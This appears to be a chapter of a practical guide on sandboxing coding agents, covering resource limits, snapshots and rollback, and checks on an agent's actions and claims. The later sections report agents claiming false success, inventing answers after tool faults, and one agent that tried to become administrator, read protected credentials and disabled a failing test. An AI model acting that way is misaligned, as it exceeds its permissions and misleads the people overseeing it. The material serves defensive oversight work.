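Thakker starts each agent with no network access and adds connections depending on what else the agent has access to. He checks whether the agent would have three things at once: private data, content from people the company doesn't control, and a way to send data out. Ana's agent has all three if it reads a stranger's bug report in a session that can also open her suppliers' prices and post to GitHub. She could keep the prices out of that session, or have the agent draft its reply, then read it and post it herself.

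## How much memory, processor time and disk should a task get?

A coding task should get a reserved amount of memory for its ordinary work and a higher limit for short peaks when it compiles code or runs tests. Memory and disk need their own limits because a test stuck in a loop can fill either one without touching a forbidden file or opening a network connection.

### Control groups

Linux limits memory, processor time and the number of processes through control groups, or cgroups. The kernel adds up what all the processes in a group use and applies each limit to the total. According to the kernel's documentation, *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), a new process starts in the group of the process that created it. So if the runner puts `npm test` in a group, every program the tests start counts towards the same limits. Groups can contain smaller groups, which can tighten the outer limits but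 not loosen them.

The runner sets a limit by writing a value to a file. The commands below do this for a group called `agent`, assuming the group exists with these controls enabled and the runner has permission to write to its files.

```
cd /sys/fs/cgroup/agent
echo 2G > memory.min
echo 4G > memory.max
echo "200000 100000" > cpu.max
echo 512 > pids.max
```

The first value protects up to 2 GB of the group's memory when the machine runs short, and the second stops the group from growing past 4 GB. The third allows 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, equal to full use of two cores. The last allows 512 processes, counting each thread separately. Ana's agent can't raise these values from inside its bubblewrap sandbox because the files are read-only there.

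### What happens at each limit

| Limit | What happens when a task reaches it | What the agent typically sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory ceiling (`memory.max`) | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process in the group | "Killed", or exit code 137 |
| Memory throttle (`memory.high`) | The kernel slows the group and takes memory back, but kills nothing | A very slow command |
| Processor quota (`cpu.max`) | The processes wait for the next period | A slower command |
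| Process count (`pids.max`) | The kernel refuses to start another process | "Resource temporarily unavailable" |
| Disk space | Writing fails | "No space left on device" |
| Time per command | The runner kills the command | A timeout message |
| Total time, steps or money | The harness ends the task | Nothing, because the run is over |

A processor quota applies even when the rest of the machine is idle. On a developer's own computer, a weight is often better because it divides processor time only when groups compete for it. The tests can use every core while Ana is at lunch, and her editor gets most of the processor time when she comes back.

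The process limit is mainly for fork bombs, programs that keep starting copies of themselves and can use up the machine's supply of processes before they reach a memory limit. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, ran many sandboxes under one user account and hit the machine's per-user process limit. Commands in 52 runs then failed to start new processes, and the researchers had to repeat those runs. A control group instead counts each sandbox's processes separately.

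Control groups can limit how fast a task reads and writes the disk, but not how much space it fills. In a preliminary run for *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) saw their smallest model enter a loop and fill the writable disk. They then capped `/tmp` at 8 GB and the administrator's home directory at 2 GB, and made everything else read-only except the task's own directory. The caps limit the damage from such a loop, but detecting the loop requires a separate mechanism.

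Both capped directories were in memory, as `/tmp` is in Ana's sandbox. The kernel counts files there as part of the group's memory. If her tests leave 3 GB of files in `/tmp` under a 4 GB memory limit, they have only 1 GB left to run in. The kernel may then kill them for exceeding the limit, although the cause looks like a disk problem. Bubblewrap's `--size` option caps the size of `/tmp`. The project is on disk, so limiting its size requires a file-system quota or a separate volume.

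### How much coding agents use

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on software tasks in containers without limits and recorded memory and processor use every second. Of the 144 runs, 33 used Claude Haiku 4.5 and 111 used GLM-4.7-Flash, which ran on the same machine.

Claude Code itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory, and the commands it started accounted for almost everything above that. Running tests or installing packages raised memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for one or two seconds. In the most extreme task, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB. Processor use averaged 13% of a single core with Haiku and 8% with GLM.

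No fixed memory cap suits a session like this. Zheng and colleagues calculate that a cap at the peak wastes more than 90% of the memory set aside, while a cap near the average kills the tests. Past runs are also a poor guide to what a run will need. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB across tasks. Three runs of the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions. In some sessions, memory use also grew as the agent repeated its tests, and up to 502 MB was never released.

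These figures come from one harness and one benchmark, and a large compiled project could need far more. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also reports low processor use, in a much larger system that creates about 3 million sandboxes a day to train and evaluate models. Around 90% of the sandboxes used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. They spend much of their time waiting for the model's next request, and they keep their memory during the wait.

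In the study by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code ran inside the same container as its commands, so exceeding the memory limit could end the agent's conversation as well as the command. A restarted agent might then solve the task in a completely different way. Putting each command in its own smaller group lets the kernel kill only that command. The researchers' prototype does this, and tells the model how much memory the command used so that it can try something smaller. The prototype also slows low-priority tasks when memory runs short. In a replay of three recorded sessions that together needed 1,233 MB but had only 1,100 MB, the kernel killed one session without the prototype and none with it.

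### A test that needs 3 GB for ten seconds

Suppose Ana's test suite normally uses a few hundred megabytes of memory but needs 3 GB for ten seconds when it starts a browser. The table shows what happens under three settings on a shared machine, ignoring swap (disk space used as extra memory).

| Setting | Other tasks are quiet | Many tasks peak together | A bug makes memory grow without end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
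| 2 GB hard cap | The kernel kills the tests | The kernel kills the tests | The kernel kills the tests at 2 GB |
| 2 GB guarantee, 4 GB ceiling | The tests pass | The tests pass if the machine can lend them 1 GB | The kernel kills the tests at 4 GB |
| No cap | The tests pass | The tests pass if the machine has 3 GB free | The machine runs out, and the kernel may kill somebody else's task |

The hard cap is the worst choice here because repeating the command doesn't help. The agent may work out that it has to run the tests in smaller batches, or it may start looking for a bug in auth.ts that isn't there.

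Guaranteeing each task some memory and setting a higher ceiling lets more tasks share the machine than reserving each task's peak. On a machine with 16 GB, 2 GB of it for the system, four tasks fit if the runner reserves the full 3 GB peak for each, and seven fit if it reserves 2 GB each. If four of the seven peak at the same time while the others idle at about 0.2 GB each, they use 12.6 GB in total. A fifth task at its peak would bring the total to 15.4 GB, more than the 14 GB available, and the kernel would have to kill a process. Per-task ceilings can't prevent this, so the runner also has to monitor total memory use.

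*MemMux* (2026) tested twelve agents with no limit on their total memory. Together they needed about 18 GiB on a machine with 15.3 GiB, so they filled the memory and pushed around 2 GiB into swap, which is much slower. When the runner enforced a total budget of 7,500 MiB, at most about five agents ran at once and the others waited. The experiment didn't measure whether waiting added more time than occasional kills would have.

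A runner that reacts to rising memory use may also act too late. The system in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) stops accepting new sandboxes when memory is 85% full, but fast growth can still trigger the kernel's out-of-memory killer first. Zheng and colleagues recorded memory use changing by 2.9 GB within one second. *TenonAgent* (2026) proposes withholding processor time from sandboxes whose memory use is growing, since a paused program can't allocate more.

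### When a limit changes which solutions are possible

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured how much these settings matter. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for agents that work on a command line, recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's cluster guaranteed each container that amount and killed any container that exceeded it. Up to 6% of tasks failed, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model. The benchmark's official leaderboard used a more lenient system that tolerated short peaks above the recommended amount.

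Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. These are the results it gives for three of them:

| Resources allowed | Failures caused by the environment | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

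Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The score barely moved because most of the agents that crashed were not heading toward a correct solution anyway. Above three times, environment failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rise to approaches that work only with plenty of resources, such as installing large packages or running test suites that need a lot of memory.

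One task asks the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents start by installing the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. A tight limit therefore favours agents that happen to use fewer resources.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Giving tasks five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems, each attempted ten times. An operator who runs each setting once would probably miss a difference that small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that SWE-bench Verified scores vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run a researcher picks.

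Benchmark scores have to be comparable, so Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the guarantee and the ceiling separately and set them close enough together that the score is the same at both. In everyday work there is no reason to block a solution that needs more memory, so Ana can set the ceiling as high as her other programs allow.

### When a slow command gives a wrong result

A shortage of processor time slows a task down, which can make it fail if there is also a time limit. For example, a test suite that needs 120 seconds of processor time and splits evenly over four cores finishes in 30 seconds. With a quota of one core it takes 120 seconds, so a runner that allows 90 seconds per command kills it.

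Slowness also matters when the agent's job is to make a program faster. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the same finished programs on reserved cores and on a crowded machine. Scores were 77% higher on average on the crowded machine, with huge differences between tasks. Running the programs a second time on reserved cores changed the scores by only 1%. An agent that relies on scores from a crowded machine can't tell whether its last edit helped.

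However, reserving cores for every task can leave much of the machine unused. In one of their experiments, the processors were 77% idle over six hours. Their system holds back the model's reply until the machine has room to run the command in it. To the agent, this delay looks like a slow model, and the command then runs at nearly its normal speed. The system completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, and changed the scores by 4% on average.

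### Limits on time and money

Without a time limit on each command, one hung program can use up the whole session. In the study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, one model started its test programs through `timeout`, a standard tool that kills a command after a set time. On one task, `timeout` killed eleven hung programs and the model carried on. A compressed version of the same model didn't use the tool, and in two of its three runs on that task, a hung program blocked the shell until the harness ended the run. The runner should set the limit itself, so that it applies whether or not the model uses `timeout`. Yang and colleagues allowed 90 seconds per command, which is too short for many builds.

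A time limit on the whole task must allow for the model's speed. García-Carrasco and colleagues doubled the benchmark's usual one-hour limit to two hours because it cut off their slower models. One model still ran out of time in seven of its twelve attempts at the hardest tasks.

Caps on steps or tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) limit spending only roughly. Each request resends the conversation so far, so later steps usually involve more text, but providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. Yang and colleagues tested removing old command outputs from the conversation, a common way to save tokens. If cached text cost as much as new text, this would save 19% and 25% for two models. If cached text cost a tenth as much, the same runs would cost 116% and 87% more, because the provider must process much of the remaining text again at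 full price after each removal. An operator who wants to control spending should therefore cap money directly and leave a margin for the last reply.

On a cloud runner, the spending cap should also include sandbox rent. Li and colleagues put processor and memory costs at 16% of the total cost of tasks run with GPT-6 Sol, and at 74% with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

### Starting values for a small web project

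For Ana's shop, with tests that peak at 3 GB and take about a minute, these values would be a reasonable start:

| Resource | Setting | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 2 GB guaranteed, 4 GB ceiling | Covers the peak and stops a runaway test |
| Processor | All cores, with a low weight | Leaves her editor responsive |
| Processes | 512 | Leaves room for parallel tests but stops a fork bomb |
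| `/tmp` | 512 MB | Fits under the memory ceiling together with the tests |
| Time per command | 5 minutes | Allows for a slow run but ends a hanging one |
| Whole task | 1 hour and $10 | Limits the loss if nobody is watching |

The kernel records figures that help in adjusting a task's memory limits. `memory.peak` holds the most memory the task's control group has used, and `memory.events` counts the processes the kernel has killed for lack of memory. If that count rises while the same tests pass outside the runner, the limit is too low.

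## How can a runner undo what an agent has done?

A runner can undo an agent's changes to files and running programs inside the sandbox by restoring a snapshot it saved beforehand. A change on another company's server needs a second action to reverse it, and a sent email or a leaked key can't be taken back.

Recovery matters more when commands are killed for exceeding their limits. If the kernel stops `npm install` halfway, for example, `node_modules` may contain only some of the packages. People often have no copy to return to. Zhong and colleagues found that in 40% of the reports that show whether recovery was possible, some or all of the loss was permanent, and in another 29%, recovery took substantial effort.

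### What belongs in a snapshot

While Ana's agent edits auth.ts, it may also have the shop's development server running in the background. The state of the session then has four parts:

- Files: auth.ts and everything else on disk that the agent's commands can change, including installed packages.
- Running processes: the development server, with its open files and connections.
- Memory: the data those processes hold, such as the version of auth.ts that the server loaded when it started.
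- The conversation: the harness's record of requests and results.

A runner has to restore files and memory together, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox*. If it restores only the files, the server keeps running code that is no longer on disk. If it restores only the memory, the server works with files that have changed since that memory was saved. Restarting the server would solve Ana's problem, but some programs take a long time to return to their earlier state. In one setup that Dong and colleagues measured, a restore took 14.2 seconds. Copying the files took 4% of that time, and restarting the agent's process and repeating its earlier commands took the rest.

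Existing systems save different parts of the state. The table shows four that Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined in *Safe to Resume?*

| System | What it saves | When it saves | What it restores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph, a framework for building agents | Conversation, intermediate results and pending steps | After each step of the workflow | The saved record, but no files |
| Cline, a coding agent | Project files, linked to a point in the conversation | After file changes and commands | Files, conversation or both, as the user chooses |
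| Hermes | Project files | Before file changes and commands it recognises as destructive | Files, and only the latest turn of the conversation |
| E2B, a cloud sandbox | All files, memory and processes in the sandbox | When the application asks | A new sandbox in the saved state |

Size limits can leave gaps too. Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB, so its snapshots can't bring back a deleted 50 MB database.

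### Restored files and an outdated conversation

Wu and colleagues give an example of how restoring the files but not the conversation can mislead an agent. The agent fixes a vulnerable file and runs the tests, which pass. The user then restores the files from before the fix, but the conversation still contains the test result from the fixed version. The agent may therefore submit the vulnerable file without fixing or testing it again.

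Cline offers this combination as an option, and Hermes can produce it when a user goes back more than one turn. Wu and colleagues ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five systems and restored a random snapshot from each run. They found mismatches that could affect the task in 240 of the Hermes runs and 249 of the Cline runs, but none in E2B, which saves the whole sandbox at one moment. However, when the harness runs outside the sandbox, as many do, the snapshot doesn't contain the conversation.

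A mismatch also makes agents worse at their work. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the project files and the conversation together each time the model makes a choice. An agent that gets stuck can pick an earlier point and summarize what it tried. The system then restores both parts and adds the summary to the conversation. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering tasks, and also tried leaving out each part in turn.

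| What the system restores | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing; the agent continues from where it is | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, with a summary | 87.8% |
| Files only, with a summary | 65.9% |
| Conversation only, with a summary | 43.9% |
| Files and conversation, without a summary | 51.2% |

Restoring only the files was barely better than restoring nothing. Restoring only the conversation was much worse, because the abandoned changes stayed on disk but the agent no longer had a record of making them. Without a summary, the agent risked repeating the mistake.

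These tasks probably favour rollback, because many involve operations that destroy data the agent needs later. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the full system raised the success rate by much less, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

### A full copy before each risky command

The simplest snapshot is a full copy of the project directory. Yan (2025), in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, built a sandbox that makes such a copy before any command that might do damage. The idea comes from database transactions, in which a group of changes either all take effect or all disappear. The sandbox handles each command as follows:

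1. A set of rules classifies the command as safe, unsafe or uncertain.
2. If the command is unsafe, such as `rm -rf /`, the sandbox refuses it.
3. If the command is safe, such as `git status`, the sandbox runs it without a snapshot.
4. If the command is uncertain, such as `pip install`, the sandbox copies the project and then runs the command.
5. If the exit code is not zero, the sandbox puts the copy back and tells the agent that it has done so.
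6. If the exit code is zero, the sandbox keeps the changes and deletes the copy.

The message in step 5 keeps the conversation consistent with the files. The weak point is that the sandbox relies on exit codes. If a command deletes the wrong directory but exits with zero, the sandbox keeps the deletion and discards the copy, unless the rules catch the command first. If a test fails, its non-zero exit code could make the sandbox erase a report that the agent needs to find the bug. Keeping each copy until the end of the session would let the sandbox restore the deleted directory, but it would use more disk space.

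In Yan's trial, the sandbox blocked all 20 destructive commands and restored the project after each of the 20 commands that failed. To measure the slowdown, Yan installed a Python package in a project of about 250 MB, which took 4.69 seconds without the sandbox and 6.51 seconds with it. The difference of 1.82 seconds is 39% of the time without the sandbox, although Yan reports it as an overhead of 14.5%.

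The delay in seconds is more useful than either percentage, because the copy takes equally long whatever the command does. A one-line edit that finishes in a few milliseconds would still have to wait 1.82 seconds. The delay grows with the project's size. At the same speed, copying 5 GB would take about 36 seconds, so 50 uncertain commands would add about half an hour to a session.

### Copying only what changes

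Copy-on-write avoids most of this work. The snapshot records only where the current data is on the disk. When a command later changes part of auth.ts, the file system writes the new data elsewhere, and the snapshot still points to the old data. So saving a large project takes little longer than saving a small one, and the snapshot needs extra space only for what changes afterwards.

This suits coding agents, which usually change very little at a time. Dong and colleagues found that a step changed, on average, about 0.005% of the file data in the sandbox and 12.2% of the process memory. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes to both. The table gives their figures for several methods. The first four rows are typical ranges, and the last two are averages from their tests.

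| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full copy of a directory | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Separate Git working copy | Files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker commit | A container's files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Copy-on-write snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| E2B | A virtual machine's files, memory and processes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
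| DeltaBox | The project's files and the agent's processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

Docker's `commit` command saves the files that have changed in a container as a new image. It doesn't save running programs, so going back means starting a new container. It also leaves out directories mounted from the host, which often include the project itself.

Git is convenient because most projects already use it, but it doesn't save ignored files, such as installed packages. An agent with write access to `.git` can also delete the history. Cline avoids both problems by keeping its snapshots in a separate Git repository that includes untracked files.

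Copy-on-write file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS require the disk to use their format, so Ana might have to move her files first. Zhong and colleagues also warn that rolling back a whole file system can discard the user's unrelated changes.

A snapshot can be slow even if it is small. *RippleCP* (2026) describes a system that packs the project files and the conversation into an archive. The compressed archives averaged 14 MB, but they took 4.38 seconds to create and 9.69 seconds to restore, and they didn't include running processes.

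### Holding changes back until someone accepts them

YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, doesn't touch the real files until the user accepts the changes. This is called staging. YoloFS covers the whole disk, so it would have helped with the clean-up command that wiped a user's home directory. A session works like this:

1. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS notes the deletion in a journal and hides the file from the agent, but leaves it on the disk.
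2. When a command changes an existing file, YoloFS first copies the file to a separate store and makes the change there.
3. After each command, YoloFS adds a marker to the journal and shows the agent which files the command changed.
4. The agent can return to any marker. YoloFS uses the journal to rebuild the files as they were at that point. It also keeps the abandoned changes, in case going back was the mistake.
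5. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

Until Ana commits the agent's changes, programs outside YoloFS, such as her editor, read the old files. This is inconvenient if she wants to follow the agent's work as it happens, but it also means a malicious Git hook or altered package can't run from her own terminal before she has had a chance to reject it.

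YoloFS added little delay in tests by Zhong and colleagues. It read and wrote files in its staging area at within 2% of the speed of Ext4, a standard Linux file system. OverlayFS, which stages changes in a layer above the original files, was up to 23% slower. This test didn't include the first copy of a file, which takes longer for large files. Taking more snapshots didn't slow YoloFS down, while OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots. In a test with the Linux kernel's source code, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. YoloFS works only on Linux and doesn't save running processes.

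### Planarian's combined snapshots

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PLANARIAN*, describe a runner that restores files and processes and can also reverse some changes on remote services. The agent's commands run in a container. To save its state, Planarian takes these steps:

1. It waits for running commands to finish and freezes the container's processes.
2. CRIU, a Linux tool for saving running programs, stores the memory that has changed since the last snapshot.
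3. ZFS takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files.
4. Planarian notes its current position in a log of the agent's remote actions, then unfreezes the processes.

The snapshot is valid only if every part succeeds. To restore it, Planarian stops the container, reverses the remote actions made after the snapshot, starting with the most recent, and then restores the files. It restores the processes last so that no program runs with the wrong files.

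AgentRewind rewinds the conversation, but Planarian keeps it and adds a notice that describes the restored state and what happened in earlier attempts, so the model can learn from them. Results from Zhuang and colleagues suggest that removing the failed steps works better. Their files-only version, which also kept the old conversation and added a summary, completed 22 percentage points fewer tasks than the full system. But neither paper compares the two designs directly, and Planarian's notice may be clearer than that summary.

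Guo and colleagues recorded agents at work and then replayed their commands with and without snapshots. Planarian took a snapshot after every command and rolled back once at the end. The comparison system did the same but saved all process memory and file changes each time.

| Tasks | Time added by Planarian | Time added by full snapshots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 system administration tasks from Terminal-Bench | 1% | 20% |
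| 16 build and configuration tasks from DevOps-Gym | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | Not measured |

These task sets are small, and an agent that rolls back more often would lose more time. But the results show that a runner can save after every command without adding much time if each snapshot contains only what has changed.

### Saving while the model is thinking

Planarian's low overhead also depends on taking snapshots while the model prepares its reply, which often takes several seconds. The agent starts no new commands during this time, so a snapshot that finishes before the reply causes no delay. If the reply takes five seconds and the snapshot takes eight, the next command has to wait three seconds, because its changes could otherwise get mixed into the snapshot.

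In the DevOps tasks, saving and restoring full snapshots took about 24 times as long as with Planarian, which was too long to hide. Shorter delays can mostly be hidden. A method tested by Dong and colleagues took roughly half a second to save but delayed the agent by only 91 milliseconds on average, and DeltaBox's snapshots caused no delay.

When the model replies quickly or requests several actions at once, the runner has less time to take a snapshot without delaying the next action. Restoring a snapshot without a delay is also harder, because the next command can't start until the old state is back.

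### Actions that reach other computers

If an agent posts a comment on GitHub and the runner then restores an earlier snapshot, the comment stays on GitHub. But the restored conversation has no record of the comment, so the agent may post it again.

Resuming from a snapshot after a failure can make an agent repeat or skip an external action, whether the runner acts first or saves first. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made a payment, sent a message or changed a remote resource. They caused a failure between the action and the record of it, then resumed from the latest snapshot. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the workflow acted first, because the agent could repeat an action it had no record of, and in 93 cases when it recorded first, because the agent could skip an action that had never happened.

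Some services can prevent repeated payments. The runner sends a unique number with each payment, and the service ignores a second request with the same number. For other services, the runner can keep its own log of actions it can't undo, separate from the snapshots. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes a system that checks this log after a restore. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the system returns the recorded response instead of paying again. If the recipient has changed, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the task. A second model decides whether two requests mean the same thing, and it can make mistakes.

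### Compensating actions

A compensating action is a new action that reverses the effect of an earlier one. Planarian uses compensating actions for databases. If Ana's agent changes the price of a mug from $12 to $2, a proxy saves the old price in the same database transaction. On rollback, the proxy writes $12 back. It rejects any request it can't reverse. Saving the old values made database requests take 1.3 times as long, but added less than 0.3% to the total task time.

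Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else is changing the same data. In a live shop, a customer might buy the mug for $2 before the rollback. The price would go back to $12, but the order would remain.

Deleting a rented server is a compensating action that works well. In Yan's example, an agent rents a server from Amazon and then fails a check, so the runner sends Amazon a request to shut the server down. This is safe because the server is new and nobody else depends on it yet. Ana pays only for the time it ran. But the runner needs the server's identifier to do this, and must store it outside the snapshot. Otherwise the rollback erases it, and the server keeps running at Ana's expense. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem with access keys. An agent creates a key, loses the record of it in a rollback, and creates another, so the first key still works but nobody is tracking it.

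Recalling an email usually fails because the message is already on the recipient's mail server, which may not act on the request, and the recipient may have read it. The runner can send a correction, but anyone who read the original will still know what it said.

Ana can revoke a leaked key, but this doesn't reverse anything the thief has already done. If her source code or her suppliers' prices leak, she can't revoke them at all. YoloFS therefore asks the user by default before a command reads anything in the home directory, rather than relying on undo to protect secrets. A runner can also hold outgoing messages until it has checked the rest of the work, as the research system Cordon does with external actions.

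## What should be checked before the agent takes its next action?

The runner should check what the last command changed and whether the task called for that change. It shouldn't rely on the exit code, because a clean-up command can delete source code and still exit with a success code, and even a harmless test failure counts as an error. If an action is hard to undo, the runner has to check it before the command runs or before its effects become permanent.

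The table shows the five possible decisions, with examples from Ana's shop.

| Decision | Evidence for it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue | The command had the intended effect, or failed in a way that helps the agent | Two tests in auth.ts still fail |
| Return an error and let the agent replan | The sandbox or an approver refused the command, or it was invalid or ran out of time | The proxy refuses an upload |
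| Restore a snapshot | The command made changes the task didn't call for, or stopped halfway | A clean-up deletes `src` |
| Ask a person | The agent lacks the rights to continue, or the request doesn't clearly cover an action that nobody can undo | The agent wants to overwrite the history on GitHub |
| End the task | An independent check passes, the agent has spent its budget, or the same failure keeps recurring | The agent has used its $10 |

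When a task ends, the runner should record why. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a harness with five final states: done, halted, paused for approval, killed, and error. Only "done" means the work passed its check. "Halted" means the agent used up its attempts, while "error" means the check didn't produce a pass or fail result. For example, if Ana's test program crashes for lack of memory, the fix in auth.ts may be fine, and asking the agent to try again would waste money.

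### Why the exit code is a poor test

The same exit code can mean very different things.

| Command | Exit code | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `grep -r expires_at src` | 1 | The search found nothing, which is good news if the agent has just renamed that field |
| `npm test` | 1 | A test failed, and the output shows where the bug is |
| `make clean` | 0 | The project's Makefile deleted `src` and `.git` |
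| `docker system prune`, with nobody to confirm it | 0 | Docker removed nothing |
| `npm test`, with its output piped into `tail` | 0 | A test failed, but the shell returned the exit code of `tail` |

The Docker example comes from *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of commands that ask a question before they act. The harness controls what answer such a command receives. If the harness closes the command's input, the command gets no reply and usually fails or falls back on a default. If the harness leaves the input open, the command waits until something stops it.

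Seven of the eight harnesses in the study, including Claude Code and Codex, close a command's input when no terminal is attached. With closed input, 18 of 156 commands (11.5%) returned exit status zero without doing their job. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they would normally require. For instance, `ssh-keygen` created a key with no passphrase. One migration script took its default, dropped a database and returned zero, and the agent reported that the rows were still there. Leaving the input open is no better, since 123 of 125 commands hung at a terminal where nobody typed.

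The researchers' tool, Receipt, keeps the input open, uses information from the kernel to detect when a program is waiting for an answer, and alerts the agent, which can then answer or stop the program. Across five models, there were 9 false claims of success with Receipt and 34 with closed input. Receipt detected 85.0% of the waits in the researchers' tests, so a runner would still need a time limit.

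An agent can repeat an external action after a misleading error or timeout, just as it can after a rollback. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action has already taken effect and retries only if it hasn't.

Some errors are easy to catch before a command runs. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that looks for broken syntax, missing programs and options that don't exist. It caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands but rejected 10.0% of valid ones. The options check caused all of these false alarms. The other two checks caught half of the errors, so a runner could refuse commands that fail either one and only warn the agent about a suspicious option.

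Quickly checking a file after each edit can reveal mistakes that no exit code would show. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) checks each Python file the agent edits and adds any problems it finds to the result the model receives.

### When the agent reports that it has finished

An agent's own account of its work is also weak evidence. In the public reports collected by Zhong and colleagues, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases where its reaction was known. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

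*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims of success with the actual state of their environment on two benchmarks. Of the cases the paper counts as potential false successes, 13% to 89% were actual false successes, depending on the model. Asking another model to judge the claim didn't solve the problem, because the judges took a confident closing message as evidence. The false success rate was 3% in settings where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, and 44–52% in the same benchmark's other settings. The settings also differed in other ways, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

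Giving agents more time doesn't necessarily help. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests agents on long programming projects, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Most failing agents stopped early and reported success, often despite evidence of the defect in their own session. One agent's type checker flagged 11 methods, and the agent decided they were acceptable.

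*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that 6–26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident but invented answer. The agents typically accepted the bad data the first time they saw it. A second model that compared the agent's work with the tools' actual output made invented answers less common.

For Ana's shop, the runner should therefore run the tests itself after the agent's last edit. It should use a copy of the tests that the agent couldn't change, since an agent can also make a test pass by weakening it.

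### Repeated failures

A stuck agent can repeat itself until the money runs out. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes 68 endless loops in the code of agent programs, and none of the loops had a firm limit on repeated steps.

The simplest stopping rule counts identical requests. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) warns the model when it makes the same request with the same arguments three times, and doesn't execute it that turn. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* also gives a reminder, and ends the run if identical failures continue.

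A counter misses an agent that makes a slightly different useless edit each time. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) handles this in two stages. A rule flags a possible loop, then a model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is still making progress. The model's instructions favour letting the agent continue if there is any sign of progress.

Some obstacles will defeat the agent whatever it tries. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, added twelve kinds of obstacle to repair tasks that agents could otherwise solve. The right response depends on the obstacle:

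| Obstacle | Example | What the agent should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A temporary fault | A Git command fails once | Retry |
| A lasting barrier | The source folder is read-only and belongs to the administrator | Check for a permitted way to recover, then ask for help |
| No way to test the fix | The agent can't read the test files | Save the fix and report it as unverified |
| Nothing to fix | The reported bug is already gone | Check this and say so |

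Agents had a budget of 80 steps and, on average, enough evidence to respond correctly after seven or eight. In 98.6% of the runs with a lasting barrier, the agent collected enough evidence, but about a third of the runs continued until the budget ran out. In one of these, the agent learned within five steps that only an administrator could let it edit the source code. It then tried to become the administrator, tried to read protected credentials, and disabled the failing test. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

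Giving agents a tool to hand the task to a person reduced the share of runs that exhausted their budget from 34.0% to 6.7%, but it also led some agents to give up on faults that a retry would have fixed. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so the researchers added a monitor to its harness that detected evidence of an obstacle and prompted a review of the remaining work. After they removed the obstacle, the model completed 21.8% of tasks with the monitor and 7.6% without it.

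The requests for help nearly always stated the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and testing. A runner could supply the missing details by attaching the list of changed files and the latest test results.

A slow start is a much weaker reason to stop than a refused permission. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li et al., 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. After 20,000 tokens, its predictors did no better than chance at separating failing from successful attempts at the same task. In simulations with a fixed token budget, letting the agent continue solved more tasks at a lower average cost than restarting from scratch in 216 of 224 settings.

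A fresh start also discards everything the agent has learned about the project. Srinivasan and colleagues cite an earlier system that restarted the agent but kept its edits, which raised the share of solved tasks from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting without the edits raised it only to 66.8%. This fits the AgentRewind results, where going back helped only if the agent also received a summary of its failed attempt.

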